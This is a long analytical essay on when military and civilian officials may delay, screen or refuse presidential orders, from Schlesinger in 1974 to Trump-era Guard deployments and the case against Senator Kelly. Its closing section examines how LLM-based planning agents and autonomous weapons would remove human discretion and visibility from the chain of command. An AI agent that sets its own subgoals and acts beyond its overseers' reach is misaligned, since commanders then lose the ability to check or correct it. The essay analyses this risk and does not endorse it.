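Some writers who defend obedience think civilian control extends beyond the president. The 2022 signatories wrote that Congress and the courts share it. The UnPopulist's *If Forced to Choose, Our Military Leaders Should Follow the Law* describes the crisis of 1866–67, when President Andrew Johnson and Congress made rival claims on the Army and left General Ulysses Grant to choose between them. Grant eventually followed the law Congress had passed, and the article treats his choice as a precedent that Congress has the better claim in peacetime. A general can cite that precedent when a statute forbids a deployment, but not when his only objection is that the president is drunk, because he then has no instruction from another branch to follow.

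### The case for a last check

The case for military resistance has grown stronger since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. United States* that presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts. Ghiotto, in *(Un)Lawful Orders*, works through an example from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent. A president loses an election, refuses to leave, invokes the Insurrection Act and orders SEAL Team 6, a Navy special operations unit, to kill his opponent. Fear of prison may no longer restrain him, so Ghiotto argues that the military should be the final check. The SEALs must refuse the order because the president's immunity does not make it lawful.

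Ghiotto doubts that the officers would refuse. The president's lawyers could give the killing what he calls a "gloss of lawfulness" by citing the president's constitutional powers or the Insurrection Act. The officers would then have to apply a vague legal standard, with advice from military lawyers whom he considers poorly suited to the question. They would face serious punishment if they refused and were wrong. He fears that they would obey, and that the military would become "the vanguard of a presidential coup".

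Ghiotto defends the refusal of unlawful orders, so his argument does not justify Schlesinger in holding back lawful ones. It does suggest why someone might want a more senior official to check orders first. The SEALs would see only an order and a legal opinion. A secretary who had watched the president for months would know how the order came about, and could act before it reached people who would have to obey it or risk committing a crime by refusing on a guess that it was illegal. But the secretary would be guessing too, and opponents of screening can fairly ask why officials who cannot reliably recognize an illegal order should be trusted to recognize an insane one.

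In *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (2025), Maurer, a law professor and retired Army lawyer, describes a rogue president who cares nothing for his legacy or for political norms, does not fear an election or impeachment, and is free from criminal liability. Few of the usual safeguards would then remain against "presidential dereliction", Maurer's term for misconduct, corruption and malpractice in office. The remaining check would be the people inside the executive branch who have to carry out the president's wishes. Maurer focuses on senior officers who receive an apparently lawful order to use force against the domestic public.

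Scholars of civil-military relations usually worry that generals will threaten democracy, but Maurer considers generals who believe they are saving it from the president. He takes their dilemma seriously because the Constitution they swear to support both protects civil rights and puts civilians in command, but he does not conclude that they may simply follow their consciences. He thinks current law leaves such officers confused, and that only a statute protecting defiance in narrow circumstances would settle the matter. Until Congress passes one, a general who defies an apparently lawful order acts at his own risk.

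The argument from catastrophe applies more widely than either Ghiotto's or Maurer's, because it covers lawful orders and weapons used abroad. A right to be wrong makes sense when people survive the mistake and can vote on it. Voters punished presidents for the war in Vietnam, and later presidents could bring the troops home, but no later president can recall a nuclear missile. If an official delays a sound launch order by ten minutes, the president can repeat it, and little is lost unless an attack is under way. If the president gave the order in a rage or while drunk, the delay may save millions of people.

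Defenders of obedience reply that officials can stretch the idea of catastrophe. Esper and Milley's list of things to prevent suggests this, since it put "strategic retreats" beside unnecessary wars. An article in War on the Rocks argues that elected representatives have years to reduce the danger of a reckless launch, and should do so instead of expecting the military to ignore a lawful order. VanLandingham thinks that Congress weakens civilian control by leaving the military as the main obstacle to an unconstitutional war. Schake said on a Lawfare podcast that the real crisis was a civilian one, in which Congress was failing to use its own powers.

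All of that may be true, but it does not help an official who has just received a dangerous order, because Congress's past failure to act does not make the order any safer. Ingber (2023), who studies bureaucratic resistance to presidents, argues that people who fear such resistance end up eroding valuable checks inside the executive branch, while people who rely on it give members of Congress and judges an excuse to neglect their own duties. Either way, the president ends up with too few constraints. Her second point applies directly to 1974 and 2021, because stories of a secretary or a general who quietly had the situation under control made new legislation look less urgent than it was.

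In *The Military Officer’s Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, Braver (2026) takes a position between the two camps. Braver spent six months observing a military college and interviewed people who write Army doctrine. He found that many in the Army already interpret their oath more broadly than its legal meaning. They often repeat a phrase from Army doctrine, that officers should "reject" an order that is "illegal, unethical or immoral". Braver thinks this standard favors refusal too much. He thinks officers should disobey only if an order is illegal or *manifestly* unethical, and that they should report the refusal to their superiors at once and accept the risk of punishment.

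Braver's rule would excuse a commander who openly refused to launch an unprovoked strike on a city. It would condemn Schlesinger's silence, and it would not help an official who merely suspects that something is wrong with the president. The "manifestly" standard is also hard to meet in the cases that worry people most, in which the target is military, the weapon is small and the president sounds calm.

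### A threshold calculation with invented numbers

A little arithmetic shows how far the argument from catastrophe reaches. Let *p* be the chance that an order is wrongful, *H* the harm of carrying out a wrongful order, and *C* the cost of blocking a proper one. An official who passes the order on can expect to cause harm of *pH*. If he blocks it, he can expect to cause harm of (1 − *p*)*C*. Delay therefore pays when

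*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

which is the same as saying that *p* must be greater than *C* / (*H* + *C*).

Suppose a president suddenly orders a nuclear strike with no report of an incoming attack. Set *H* at 1,000 and *C*, the harm from a legitimate strike happening some hours late, at 10. Delay is then justified if *p* is above 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. An official who is 95 percent sure that the order is proper should still hold it, because doing so avoids an expected harm of 50 (5 percent of 1,000) and causes an expected harm of 9.5 (95 percent of 10). These numbers, like all those below, are made up, but any very large *H* will give a similar result.

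The result changes once *C* includes the harm from failing to answer a real attack. Suppose that harm is 2,000, counting both the forces lost on the ground and the encouragement to enemies who learn that American orders can stall. If there is a 1 percent chance that a proper order is a response to an attack the official has not heard about, *C* rises by 20, to 30. If warning systems have confirmed an attack, *C* rises by the full 2,000, and the official should pass the order on unless he is about two-thirds sure that it is wrongful.

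| Invented case | *H* | *C* | Delay pays if *p* is above | Choice when *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack reported; delay costs only time | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | Delay |
| No attack reported; 1% chance that there is one | 1,000 | 30 | 2.9% | Delay |
| The same, with the cost of a precedent added | 1,000 | 230 | 18.7% | Pass on |
| Confirmed incoming attack | 1,000 | 2,010 | 66.8% | Pass on |
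| Disputed conventional bombing raid | 20 | 10 | 33.3% | Pass on |

In the third row, later officials cite this precedent when they block 20 proper orders, each block doing 10 units of harm. That adds 200 to *C*, and a 5 percent suspicion no longer justifies delay. This probably understates the effect, because officials are even more likely to imitate a colleague who was right. Milley reportedly had Schlesinger in mind, and people remember Schlesinger because they think Nixon really was dangerous. If the 200 follows from every blocked order, wrongful or proper, the threshold rises to about 22 percent. But some later officials might use the precedent to stop wrongful orders, which would lower the threshold again.

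The calculation also depends on the assumption that delay stops a wrongful order, but a determined president can telephone someone else. If delay has only a one-in-five chance of stopping the order, the expected harm it prevents falls from 1,000 to 200, and the threshold in the second row rises from 2.9 to 13 percent. A few minutes' delay may be enough to ruin the response to a real attack, while stopping a wrongful order may require a much longer delay.

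The largest uncertainty is *p*. No one can measure it, and the official who estimates it may be frightened, ambitious or opposed to the president's policy. In 1974 one of the chiefs thought Schlesinger was the one "coming unglued". Smith would object even to a perfect estimate, since an officer who calculates whether obeying would do more good than harm has already given himself a veto. Arithmetic can't resolve that objection, but it does show that justifying screening for an unprovoked nuclear strike doesn't justify it for a troop withdrawal or a choice of bombers, where the harm is smaller and a later decision can often repair it.

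### Objecting in the open

Officials and former officials can also resist a president without concealing anything from him. On 3 January 2021, three days before the attack on the Capitol, the *Washington Post* published *All 10 living former defense secretaries*, a letter by Carter, Cheney and the eight other living former secretaries of defense. They wrote that the time for questioning the election results had passed, and that using the armed forces to settle election disputes would be dangerous, unlawful and unconstitutional. They warned that civilians and officers who directed or carried out such measures could face criminal penalties. They also named Christopher Miller, the acting secretary, and called on him and his subordinates to cooperate fully with the incoming administration.

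Esper signed the letter from ten former defense secretaries eight weeks after Trump dismissed him. Like his press conference, the letter was an attempt to forestall an order by speaking before anyone gave it, but this time he had no office and no duty to the president that the statement might breach. The signatories came from both parties and included Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld. They could make it harder for anyone in the Pentagon to claim later that he had thought an order to overturn the election was normal, though they could not intercept one. It is unknown whether they changed anything, because Trump gave the military no such order.

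The 2022 statement is broader and more cautious. According to a *Washington Post* report that Dunlap cites, Feaver organized it with General Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, after Trump and some of his advisers had alarmed Pentagon leaders. The text does not mention Trump. Its signatories encourage officers to seek clarification, raise questions about the wider effects of a proposed action and suggest alternatives, all of which they consider support for civilian control. They say senior leaders are responsible for making sure that a president's order is legal, whatever process produced it. They also write that during an election the military must assist the current president and prepare for whomever the voters choose.

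Esper's arguments in the Oval Office in June 2020 and his offer of the National Guard would have been consistent with these principles, had they been in force. If a president who seems to have lost his judgment gives a lawful order, the principles offer officials no option except to give more advice and then obey. This omission looks deliberate, since Esper and James Mattis both signed the principles and had both served a president they distrusted.

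Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and military lawyer, thinks the signatories made the field look more settled than it is. He cites Krebs and his colleagues, who found broad agreement that officers should keep their views on operations confidential, but also found that some scholars think officers should publicly challenge patently illegal and immoral orders. Dunlap also has a more practical worry, that young soldiers who read the statement's single list of best practices will copy the generals. Habits of questioning that people tolerate in the Pentagon may be wrong for a soldier who receives an order in the field.

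An essay in Just Security, another website on law and national security, is more specific about the advice military leaders owe civilians. It separates "can we", a question of law, from "should we", a question of wisdom. Military leaders plainly have a duty to address the first. The essay treats their part in the second as debatable, but holds that they are equipped to help civilians with a limited set of such questions. On that view, a chairman who thinks a lawful strike is a bad idea is doing his job if he says so to the president.

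Shulkitas has proposed a procedure he calls deliberative friction for officers whose advice has failed. An officer with a credible constitutional concern about a lawful order submits a signed, written objection to the commander and sends a copy to an inspector general, an internal watchdog. The commander still decides whether to go ahead. If he does, the order takes effect, but the signed objection remains on file.

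Shulkitas uses the term "constitutional corrosion" for harm that builds up through many lawful steps, such as emergency powers under real statutes, deployments that lawmakers permitted but never intended, and loyalty tests that look like routine personnel decisions. He compares it to welding a ship's hull, where each seam looks unremarkable until the vessel is complete. One officer may see only one step, but inspectors general and congressional committees could compare records from many officers and look for a pattern. Shulkitas also considers a case in which the officer is wrong, as some will be. A mistaken memo does little harm because it has not stopped anything, whereas a mistaken refusal might have crippled an operation.

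Deliberative friction could not have replaced what Schlesinger attempted, because it records an order but still lets it through. He wanted to stop the order, and he left no record that anyone has found. In a nuclear crisis, the inspector general would receive the memo after the missiles had landed. Deliberative friction is better suited to events like those of the summer of 2020, when officers moved troops toward Washington over several days and members of Congress struggled for weeks to learn who had ordered what. Federal law already protects service members who communicate lawfully with Congress or an inspector general, and the Pentagon has procedures for investigating reprisals against them. But those procedures begin only after an officer complains of a reprisal, and by then he may have lost his post.

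## How a president can remove or deter officials who resist

Informal screening stops when the official who does it leaves office, because his successor has no duty to continue it. If a secretary of defense resists, the president can choose the next one more carefully. He can also punish officials after they leave, which warns those still serving. And he can replace the lawyers whose advice gives an officer grounds to object. Trump did some of this at the end of his first term and all of it in his second, which began in January 2025.

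### Dismissal and the choice of successors

A president needs no reason to dismiss a Cabinet secretary. War on the Rocks' *Guardians or Guardrails?* calls his power to compel the removal of a Cabinet member or a military officer "unquestioned". Officers have slightly more formal protection. In peacetime a president cannot expel an officer from the service without a court-martial, but he can remove the officer from his post, which leaves the officer with no orders to delay.

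Trump fired Esper on Twitter on 9 November 2020. He passed over Esper's deputy and named Christopher Miller, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, acting secretary. The Senate had already confirmed Miller for the counterterrorism job, so Trump could appoint him without another vote. Two days after firing Esper, Trump signed the order to withdraw from Afghanistan and Somalia that Milley then argued against.

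In his second term Trump also replaced the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. On 21 February 2025 he dismissed General Charles Q. Brown Jr., who had served less than a year and a half of a four-year term. Pete Hegseth had called for Brown's removal, mainly over diversity programs, before becoming secretary of defense that January. The dismissal is therefore poor evidence that Trump was punishing resistance to an order, but it let him pick the next chairman. He chose Dan Caine, a retired three-star Air Force general. The law normally requires a chairman to have been vice chairman, head of a service or head of a combatant command. Caine had been none of these, so Trump waived the requirement.

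Hegseth has removed more than two dozen senior generals and admirals, according to IBTimes UK's *Retired US General Says US Military Leaders Are Duty-Bound*. They include General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, whom he dismissed on 2 April 2026, during a war with Iran. The article presents the removals as a purge of the officers most likely to push back, but it names no military order that George resisted. The quarrel it reports between George and Hegseth was over Hegseth's decision to block four officers' promotions. George's dismissal may still have deterred others, because a general who sees a colleague lose his job after a dispute about promotions might expect to lose his own if he held up a strike.

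Dismissing an official who refuses an order helps a president only if a replacement will carry it out. In October 1973 Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. If four out of five eligible officials would refuse an order and each decided independently, the chance of three refusals in a row would be 0.8³, or about 51 percent, and the chance of five in a row about 33 percent. These figures overstate the protection, because a president can find out what candidates think before choosing one. But dismissals can also hurt a president politically. The public outcry over those of 1973 helped start the impeachment inquiry that Nixon still faced the following summer.

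### Los Angeles, with a willing secretary

In June 2025, protests against federal immigration raids broke out in Los Angeles, and some turned violent. Trump took command of 4,000 members of California's National Guard over the objections of Governor Gavin Newsom and sent 700 Marines. Hegseth supported the deployment and signed the orders.

In 2020, Esper used Guard troops from willing governors to keep active-duty soldiers off the streets. That was not possible in Los Angeles in 2025, because the governor did not want the troops and Trump took them anyway. Nor did anyone keep the active-duty force outside the city, as Esper had done with the paratroopers. Hegseth's agreement probably explains part of the difference, but the severity of the unrest does not, since the violence in 2020 was more widespread. Trump also had a new legal theory that Esper never had to answer. He relied on a little-used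 statute rather than the Insurrection Act. The statute lets a president call up the Guard if there is a rebellion or if he cannot execute federal law with "the regular forces".

California sued, and Judge Charles Breyer quickly ordered Trump to return the Guard to Newsom. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put that order on hold, saying courts owed the president "a great level of deference", according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). Another panel relied on that decision in the autumn when it sided with Trump over troops in Portland, Oregon. The Portland decision rested partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false, the newspaper reports. In September 2025 Breyer ruled separately that the troops in Los Angeles had broken the Posse Comitatus Act by doing police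 work, and the Ninth Circuit put that ruling on hold too.

The Supreme Court changed the legal position on 23 December 2025 in *Trump v. Illinois*, a case about Chicago. It held by six votes to three, at a preliminary stage, that "the regular forces" probably means the regular military. A president who wants to call up the Guard on this ground must therefore show that even the military could not execute the laws. Because of the Posse Comitatus Act, he would first need some other legal authority to use soldiers as police, and without it he can seldom meet the test.

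The administration then stopped defending its control of the California Guard (Davis Vanguard, *Trump Administration Concedes Court Battle over California National Guard*, 2026). On 31 December, the Ninth Circuit let Breyer's latest order take effect. About 300 Guard members were still under Trump's command by then (SFist, *Ninth Circuit Rules That Trump Must Return Control of National Guard*, 2025). Trump said he was withdrawing troops from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, and that they might return "in a much different and stronger form".

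On 23 October 2026 the three judges who had first sided with Trump ruled against him, two to one. The majority held that he had broken the statute and taken a power that belongs to Congress, and that his claim of a rebellion fell outside any "range of honest judgment". The Justice Department had tried to drop its appeal before the ruling. RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026) explains that the majority refused partly because the government could otherwise have escaped a binding precedent and made the same arguments again later. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* reports that Judge Mark Bennett dissented because he thought the panel should have let the department drop the appeal.

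The ruling binds later Ninth Circuit panels, but it does not stop the Guard deployment in Washington, which rests on a different provision, according to UA.News' *US court rules Trump’s California National Guard deployment unlawful*. It also does not change the Insurrection Act. Esper got the paratroopers sent home within a week, while the courts took more than six months to return the last of California's Guard and 16 months to rule that Trump had taken control of it unlawfully. But the courts set a rule that binds the next president and the next defense secretary, which Esper could not do.

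### Replacing and overruling the lawyers

On the evening of Brown's dismissal, Hegseth announced that he was also seeking new judge advocates general, the officers who head the services' legal corps. Judge advocates are military lawyers who tell commanders whether a target or operation is lawful. Maurer, the former Army lawyer who has written about rogue presidents, says in Just Security's *Can We Do This?* that Hegseth regarded the senior lawyers of the Army and Air Force as possible "roadblocks" and replaced them with less experienced National Guard generals. According to Maurer, this was contrary to past practice and to the statutes on how to choose judge advocates general.

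Federal law forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with these lawyers' independent advice, but it does less to protect their careers. Hegseth can't easily replace all of the roughly 5,000 active-duty military lawyers, and most of them probably still give the advice they would have given before, though those who hope for promotion have seen what happened to the people at the top.

A president can also get a different legal opinion from civilians. According to a former Army lawyer writing in the Deccan Herald, the senior military lawyer at Southern Command, the combatant command for South America, reportedly disapproved of the strikes on suspected drug boats. More senior officials overruled him, including some at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard professor and former senior Justice Department official, calls that office's memo on the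 strikes a "golden shield" because it protects subordinates from prosecution if they stay within its limits. Such a memo strengthens the law's existing bias toward obedience.

Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led Southern Command, reportedly raised concerns about the strikes and in October 2025 decided to step down. His departure is consistent with advice that Caine's legal counsel reportedly gave, that a commander who concludes that he has received an unlawful order should ask to retire. Retiring lets the commander avoid a court-martial, and it lets the president avoid a public refusal and fill the vacancy. The strikes continued and had killed more than 200 people by the time Maurer wrote in August 2026.

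### Measures against Milley

Milley retired in September 2023. On 20 January 2025, in his last hours as president, Joe Biden pardoned him for any federal offenses he might have committed since 2014, to protect him from prosecution under Trump. After Trump's inauguration that day, the Pentagon took down Milley's portrait. On 28 January Hegseth withdrew Milley's security clearance and the bodyguards provided because of Iranian threats. He also told the Pentagon's inspector general to examine Milley's conduct and consider whether Milley should lose rank in retirement. Hegseth's chief of staff justified the measures by saying that undermining the chain of command damages national security.

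A pardon protects a retired general from prosecution, but not from losing his clearance, bodyguards or rank. None of the measures against Milley required anyone to prove in court that his meeting with the war room's officers or his calls to Li were unlawful. Anyone considering similar actions must now consider that the president or an ally may return to office.

### The lawmakers' video and the case against Senator Kelly

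On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress released a video urging service members to refuse illegal orders. The six were Senators Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin and Representatives Jason Crow, Chris Deluzio, Maggie Goodlander and Chrissy Houlahan. "Our laws are clear: you can refuse illegal orders," Kelly said. They gave no example of such an order. Trump called the video "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!" and Slotkin said threats then flooded her office.

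The *Deccan Herald* columnist, who had given thousands of soldiers the same message about illegal orders in briefings, did not consider it radical. He complained that soldiers already knew it and needed to be told which orders were illegal. He compared a platoon leader told to shoot a prisoner with a pilot told to bomb a farmhouse where insurgents are hiding. In his view, the platoon leader must refuse, but the pilot, who cannot see inside the house and is told that a lawyer has approved the strike, should drop the bomb.

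The administration singled out Kelly because he draws retirement pay as a Navy captain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?* explains that the government can recall a military retiree to active duty and discipline him under military law. None of the other five could be disciplined this way. On 5 January 2026, Hegseth censured Kelly and began proceedings to reduce his retired rank and pay, the penalty Hegseth had raised for Milley a year earlier. In the censure letter, Hegseth also warned Kelly that he might face prosecution if he continued. Kelly could write a rebuttal but had no right to appeal, according to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

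Prosecutors also tried to charge all six under a law against counseling insubordination or mutiny in the armed forces, but a grand jury declined to indict them. Two days later, on 12 February, Judge Richard Leon blocked Kelly's punishment and wrote that the government had "trampled" on his freedom of speech, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from downgrading Sen. Mark Kelly's military rank, pay* reports. Leon reasoned that courts had let the military restrict active-duty members' speech but had never extended this to retirees, according to Rizzo's *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*.

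Hegseth appealed, and three judges heard the case on 7 May. His main precedent was *Parker v. Levy* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an Army doctor who had urged soldiers to disobey deployment orders for Vietnam. Judge Nina Pillard replied that Kelly had spoken only of illegal orders, according to Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026). The government's lawyer conceded that Kelly had never used the words "disobey lawful orders", but said Hegseth had inferred that meaning from a pattern of statements (Law&Crime, *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede*). There are about two million military retirees, and according to Mountain Media News' *Whether Sen. Mark Kelly advised ‘disobedience’ to service members argued*, the lawyer told the judges that those who wanted to speak as Kelly had were free to resign their commissions.

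The appeal was still pending on 12 November 2026 (Murray, *Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on*, 2026). The House had just shelved a Republican-led attempt to impeach Hegseth that was based partly on his treatment of Kelly. A week later, Kelly marked the video's anniversary with other lawmakers and accused Trump of threatening more members of Congress with prosecution (KJZZ, *Sen. Kelly marks 1 year since he told service members*, 2026).

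So far Kelly has kept his rank and pay. Even if he wins, serving officers will gain little, because Leon's reasoning depends on Kelly being retired. They remain under the stricter rule of *Parker v. Levy*, and few could afford a year of litigation against the secretary of defense.

### The threat to Iran's power plants

On 6 April 2026, four days after Hegseth dismissed George, Trump said the United States had a plan to destroy every bridge and power plant in Iran. He threatened to carry it out unless Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, by the following evening. IBTimes UK reports that more than 100 international law experts thought this would be a war crime, and that Trump later backed away from the deadline but not the threat. Margaret Donovan and Rachel VanLandingham, former military lawyers, urged those in the chain of command to trust their training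 and "remember their oaths".

Mark Hertling, a retired lieutenant general who once commanded the Army in Europe, had described in March how he thought such an order would be handled. Legal advisers and the boards that review targets would examine it. Commanders would ask for clarification, try to narrow the order and, in the most extreme case, conclude that they could not lawfully carry it out. He expected this process to delay the order, mostly because people would be doing their assigned jobs.

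The breadth of Trump's threat made the legal objection unusually strong. The law of war requires commanders to judge each target separately, and nobody could have done that for every power plant in a country. If a commander had cut the list to a few plants that supplied military bases, the order might have become lawful, and he would have had weaker grounds for refusing it. Hertling's process could therefore have prevented the worst version of the attack while helping the president carry out a smaller one. Whether it would have worked as he described depends partly on the lawyers, and Hegseth had replaced several of the most senior ones.

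### Caine on the chairman's role

In June 2026 Caine told graduates of the National Defense University that military leaders should answer "can we do this?" and leave "should we do this?" to civilians. He said of the second question, "we don't do that in our business". Maurer responded with his essay, which argues for letting officers help with some "should we" questions. He cites John Kennedy, who told the Joint Chiefs after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961 that he regarded them as "more than military men" and expected their help with the whole problem.

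Maurer quotes General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, who said in 2017 that he would tell the president if an order to launch a nuclear strike was illegal, and that the president would then ask what would be legal. In March 2026, more than a year after Brown's dismissal, General Gregory Guillot, who led Northern Command, told a senator that he would not follow an unlawful order to put troops at polling places. The removals had therefore not stopped every commander from saying he would refuse an illegal order.

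Caine did not say that he would carry out an illegal order, but if he keeps to his rule, he will not give the kind of advice Milley gave in June 2020. Milley told Trump that police and the National Guard could cope without active-duty troops, which was partly a judgment about what the troops could achieve and partly a judgment that Trump should not send them. A chairman who avoids judging whether a president should give an order gives up open advice, which is the most legitimate way to stop a lawful but reckless order.

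### What service members say they would do

If senior officials are easy to replace, the people below them matter more. The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty troops between 13 and 30 June 2025, while the Marines and the National Guard were in Los Angeles, and reported the results in *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (Air Force Times, 2025). Only 9 percent said they would "obey any order", 9 percent did not know and 2 percent had no comment. The remaining 80 percent recognized a duty to disobey some orders. When the researchers asked troops to describe such orders in their own words, 26 percent mentioned harming civilians.

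Fewer were willing to refuse a particular order. When asked about an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 percent of respondents who got that question first said they would obey, compared with 56 percent of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. A reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised the share willing to disobey an order to shoot them by 8 percentage points. Across the scenarios, which also included torturing prisoners and starving civilians, between a third and a half said they would be willing to disobey.

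Some of those who would resist said they would confront their superiors. Others planned to resist without saying so, by asking questions, creating diversions, deserting or becoming "violently ill". Some of these tactics are smaller-scale versions of Laird's excuses in 1969.

Senior officers claim more independence. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation* describes an anonymous survey of 221 lieutenant colonels, colonels and their Navy equivalents at three war colleges, which prepare officers for high command. Most thought officers should exercise moral discretion when necessary. Only about 18 percent of the students responded, and those who feel strongly about dissent may have been more likely to answer.

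Whether troops would actually disobey is "a murkier question", according to Charli Carpenter, who directs the Human Security Lab (UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*). Changing the order of the survey questions shifted the results by 13 points, which suggests that many respondents had no settled intention. The survey also told them that the target was a city full of civilians, which a missile crew would not know. Refusing on a questionnaire carries no penalty, but a real refusal could end in a court-martial, perhaps with a Justice Department memo as evidence that the order was lawful. The survey could also underestimate disobedience, since a soldier who expects to obey may find that he cannot fire when he sees the people in front of him.

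Even a perfect survey of the armed forces would not predict what a president could get done, because that also depends on how many people he needs. If he needs thousands of soldiers to police a city, a third of them refusing would cause him serious trouble, and work by the criminologist Eva Whitehead shows that one refusal makes others easier. But the views of the other million or so matter little when he needs only one secretary and one general, because he can keep looking until he finds two who agree with him.

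### The defense of removal and compliance

Defenders of the president can reply that all this is civilian control working as it should. Voters elect a president to carry out his policies, and he can't do that through officials who oppose them. Dismissal is also more open than screening, since the public knew that Trump had dismissed Esper and Brown and could hold it against him. And no law entitles an official to keep his job while frustrating the president's orders.

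Officials who comply may simply be doing their jobs. In an essay quoted in *Another must-read from Dan Maurer* (2024), Maurer writes that an officer has no legal ground for disobeying a lawful order, even an unethical one. The Los Angeles deployment shows how hard it can be to tell whether an order is lawful. From June 2025, an officer there could point out that an appeals court had let the deployment go ahead. The same judges did not decide that it had been unlawful until October 2026, 16 months later, so it would be unreasonable to blame the officer for failing to see this within a week.

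This is a good defense of dismissal and of ordinary obedience. It is a weaker defense of the measures against Milley and Kelly, who no longer held any military post from which they could obstruct an order, so punishing them could only affect what other people say and do. Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026), in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk*, argue that military leaders must be able to raise legal concerns and challenge questionable orders without fear of retaliation. A president has his own reasons to want that, since he can't tell whether a frightened general agrees with him. Caine may avoid "should we" because he believes, as Huntington did, that soldiers should stay out of policy, or because of what happened to Brown and George. Outside observers, and perhaps the president, would be unable to tell which.

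## What automated execution does to these checks

A president who dismisses a reluctant official still has to find someone else to carry out the order. Under automated execution, software or machines carry it out, with few or no people needed. No American president has commanded a force that works this way, so this section relies heavily on argument, along with the three cases involving human officials and some systems in early use.

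### What the human checks needed

Schlesinger, Esper and Milley all depended on the order having to go through a person. Schlesinger's instruction could work only if a general took the call from the White House. Milley's meeting could work only if an officer in the war room heard from the president before the launch crews did. Esper had to be in the Oval Office himself.

The officials also needed time to call someone. General Brown expected to learn of an unusual troop order within two minutes, and the troops would then have taken hours to arrive. Milley had six days between Trump's first order to leave Afghanistan and the second, but he would have had minutes in a nuclear launch.

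These checks also depended on the president needing many people to carry out an order. To put 10,000 soldiers into Washington, Trump would have needed the soldiers, their officers, and the crews to fly and drive them there. Any of them could have refused, and many more could have asked a question that reached the Pentagon.

Those people needed some discretion in interpreting orders. "Send troops to Washington" leaves open which unit, which base and which day, and Esper used that discretion when he stopped the paratroopers outside the city.

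Finally, other people had to be able to see what was happening. Brown relied on a command center to notice a strange order, and in 2020 reporters soon knew which units had moved. Visibility can expose an official who screens orders as well as a president who misuses them, so it was the only condition Schlesinger had reason to fear.

### Software that advises, plans or attacks

Software that only advises leaves all five conditions formally in place. It sorts intelligence or suggests targets, and an officer still decides and passes on the order. But it leaves officials less time and fewer good excuses for delay. In 1969, Laird could stall by citing exercises and readiness. A president who had current readiness figures on a screen, and a workable plan an hour after asking for one, would be harder to put off. Advice can also help an objector. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting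 Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, suggests that software might compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. A commander could then cite an anomaly as a reason to pause without seeming to disobey.

Software that plans and assigns tasks affects these checks more. Before anyone can act on a broad order, someone has to break it into many small ones. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, gives the example of "Take and hold this island", which becomes instructions such as "Steer this ship to these coordinates". Staff officers do this work today and learn from it what the operation is for.

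*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines software agents that could take over much of that work. They use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to interpret a goal, plan the steps and direct other programs and equipment. An agent told to keep control of the air over one sector could set its own subgoals and reorder them when a new aircraft appeared on radar, without waiting for a person to change its tasks. Davidovic argues that human judgment then has little real effect in that part of the operation, because the agent both takes the initiative and interprets the goal.

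She is concerned with whether commanders can control such agents, not whether officers can resist a president. But reluctant officers rely on being able to interpret orders. If an agent turns the president's words directly into tasks, no staff officer chooses a slower unit or a more distant base, and nobody calls the secretary to ask whether the president meant it. Such software therefore removes most of the discretion below the top level and many of the people who would have received the order, and it makes the order much less visible inside the Pentagon.

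Autonomous weapons remove the people who would otherwise fire. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon classifies these weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A supervised weapon can choose targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon needs no further human action once someone has activated it. A president who uses a fully autonomous weapon no longer needs the cooperation of the people it replaces, and after activation there may be no time to call anyone. The operator of a supervised weapon keeps a little discretion if the engagement is slow enough to use it.

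Planning software would do more damage to informal screening than autonomous weapons would, although the public debate is mostly about the weapons. Schlesinger and Milley tried to influence the officers who relay orders, not the people who carry them out. If a human staff still has to plan for, move and release an autonomous missile, those officers keep their role. Planning software could remove them even if soldiers still fired every weapon. The soldiers would be in the position of Blair's missile crew, who saw a valid instruction and knew nothing about how it came to be issued.

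### Thought experiment: Schlesinger with no commander to relay the order

Suppose that in August 1974 Nixon could have sent an order from the White House to software controlling armed vehicles near Washington. The software would have confirmed that the order came from the president and sent the vehicles. Schlesinger had asked the chiefs to hold such an order and report it, but no chief or base commander would have received it. A screen in the command center might have shown the movement within seconds, faster than Brown's two minutes, but the vehicles would already have been on the road. Schlesinger would have needed someone with the technical means to stop them.

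Schlesinger's backup plan, which relied on the 82nd Airborne, would also have been worse if machines had replaced the Marines. He dreaded a clash between the two forces, and Blaine Taylor doubted that troops would have fired on a crowd. Machines would not have been held back by a reluctance to fire on other Americans, so only the paratroopers would have hesitated.

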